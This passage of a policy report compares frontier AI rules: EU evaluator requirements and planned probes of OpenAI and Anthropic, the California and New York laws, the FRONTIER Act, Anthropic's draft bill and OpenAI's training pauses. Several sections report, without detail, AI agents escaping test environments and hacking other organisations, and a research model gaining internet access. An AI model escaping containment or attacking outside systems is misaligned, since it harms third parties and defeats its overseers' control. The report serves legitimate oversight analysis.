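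A developer is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered unattractive terms.

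The evaluators cannot veto a launch. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale. In some circumstances the developer may send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office could receive the full report three weeks after the model is released.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

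On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. They would concern the incidents disclosed in the summer, in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In October the Commission had asked both companies for details, including whether the agents had attacked anyone in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent these requests and was assessing the replies.

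The Commission is therefore still using the first of its powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of the rules. The Commission may have trouble going further, because the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed the Act's reach as soon as the inquiries became public. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

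Both sides could find support in the Act's wording. The exemption plainly mentions testing. But the developer of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks from its "development", and that duty would mean little if it began only at launch. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test when the agent reaches a real company's computers, and the developers could reply that they never planned for it to do so. Developers would find the exemption much harder to use for any model that was already on sale at the time.

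A broad exemption would keep the Commission from intervening on a model during the period when a delay would be least disruptive. But under a narrow exemption, a company that expects to be fined for what goes wrong in its tests may run fewer of them or disclose less. Both companies had made their incidents public.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess that risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum, so a developer could report that outside evaluators did very little. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per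 violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition and made the law similar to California's, although New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

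Neither California nor New York requires an outside evaluation or lets an official hold back a model because it is dangerous. A developer can break their laws by hiding a risk, but not simply by taking one that it has honestly described. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, an Illinois bill, SB 315, differs from these laws mainly in requiring independent audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal government has a voluntary testing framework. In June 2026, it used an export control order to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. LawAI, a legal research group, called the order a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework.

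The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September and, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, to add rules on containing models.

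The bill would require large developers to have an annual outside audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework is good enough. This organisation would assess models that the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

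A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their testing methods for approval. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. Developers would have to give the organisations unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The organisations would have to report any material limits on what they were able to see. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before officials read it.

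The verifier would report at least every six months, but a developer would not have to wait for a report before launching a model. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no agreed number defines when they do. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

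If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, and it would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait.

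The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. Commerce could therefore hold a model for up to 135 days before it had to make a fresh finding:

45 + 90 = 135 days

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but the model would be off the market while the two sides argued. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chose, would be judging the Secretary's own order. Except on constitutional claims, no court could intervene until the order became final.

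### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a law that would require developers to test their models and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, according to Quartz (2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the bill's main terms.

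| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a Commerce Department licence | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who hires them | The developer, under federal rules on conflicts of interest | The developer, which may not make payment depend on the results |
| Warning of imminent danger | To the Secretary within 72 hours of the finding | To Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
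| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Evidence | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | A detailed case, which the court judges without deference to Commerce or the evaluator |
| When the block begins | When the developer receives the order | When the court grants the request |

The two bills set a similar threshold for harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both would also override state laws on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois measures as the ones the FRONTIER Act is meant to override.

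*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted courts to guard against its abuse while still acting quickly in an emergency. The draft took its harm threshold from California law. Cimino also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants Congress to pass, and he promised to revise the section on state laws.

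Anthropic had reason to fear abuse after the June order, which it called disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). A judge would at least have asked the government for its evidence.

Hashim objects that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. It would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A federal judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce would presumably raise that harm, but the requirement still favours the developer.

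Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, argues that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some AI accidents may be impossible to undo. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so going to court need not be slow. Evidence is a bigger obstacle than speed. Mowshowitz notes that the evaluator, chosen by the company, may be the government's only source of information inside the company, and under Anthropic's draft the court would not have to give that evaluator's opinion any special weight.

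Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. That should discourage the worst audits. But developers would still choose among the licensed verifiers, so a strict one could lose business to a more lenient one. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would give them less reason to be careful.

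King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers' methods change as the science does. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen those standards. Even so, Hashim prefers parts of Anthropic's draft, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

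The FRONTIER Act also has weaknesses. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the office will be underpowered and objects that officials could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, covering those models would require a new law. The worry about the office is realistic, because the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre has a small budget and has had several changes of director.

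The FRONTIER Act might also protect Anthropic better than the company's own draft. It would make the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That could rule out another order like the one against Fable 5, unless the government gave a different reason. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

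### OpenAI's pauses

Developers can also delay their own work. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

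In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the changes it had made. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

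Because of the reviews, OpenAI staff who want to advance a model now have to argue that it is safe, much as a reactor company does when it applies for a licence. But OpenAI itself decides whether to accept the argument, and it can change the rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

The pauses were probably a setback for OpenAI, since its most capable models made no progress in training for 11 days. This is good evidence that the company took the incidents seriously. But OpenAI chose when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended, and it did not have to satisfy anyone outside the company before resuming training. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that an outsider could have forced it to stop.

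Outside pressure may still have played a part. OpenAI's agents had hacked another company in July, the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, and Congress was considering a bill that would let officials suspend a model's development. OpenAI could well have paused to avoid something worse, but its public conduct would look much the same if it had acted only out of concern for safety or to protect its own computers. A better test of outside power would be a case in which the developer wanted to continue and an outsider made it wait. The postponement of GPT-5.6 in June comes closer because the White House asked for it, although OpenAI agreed and no court or statute compelled it.
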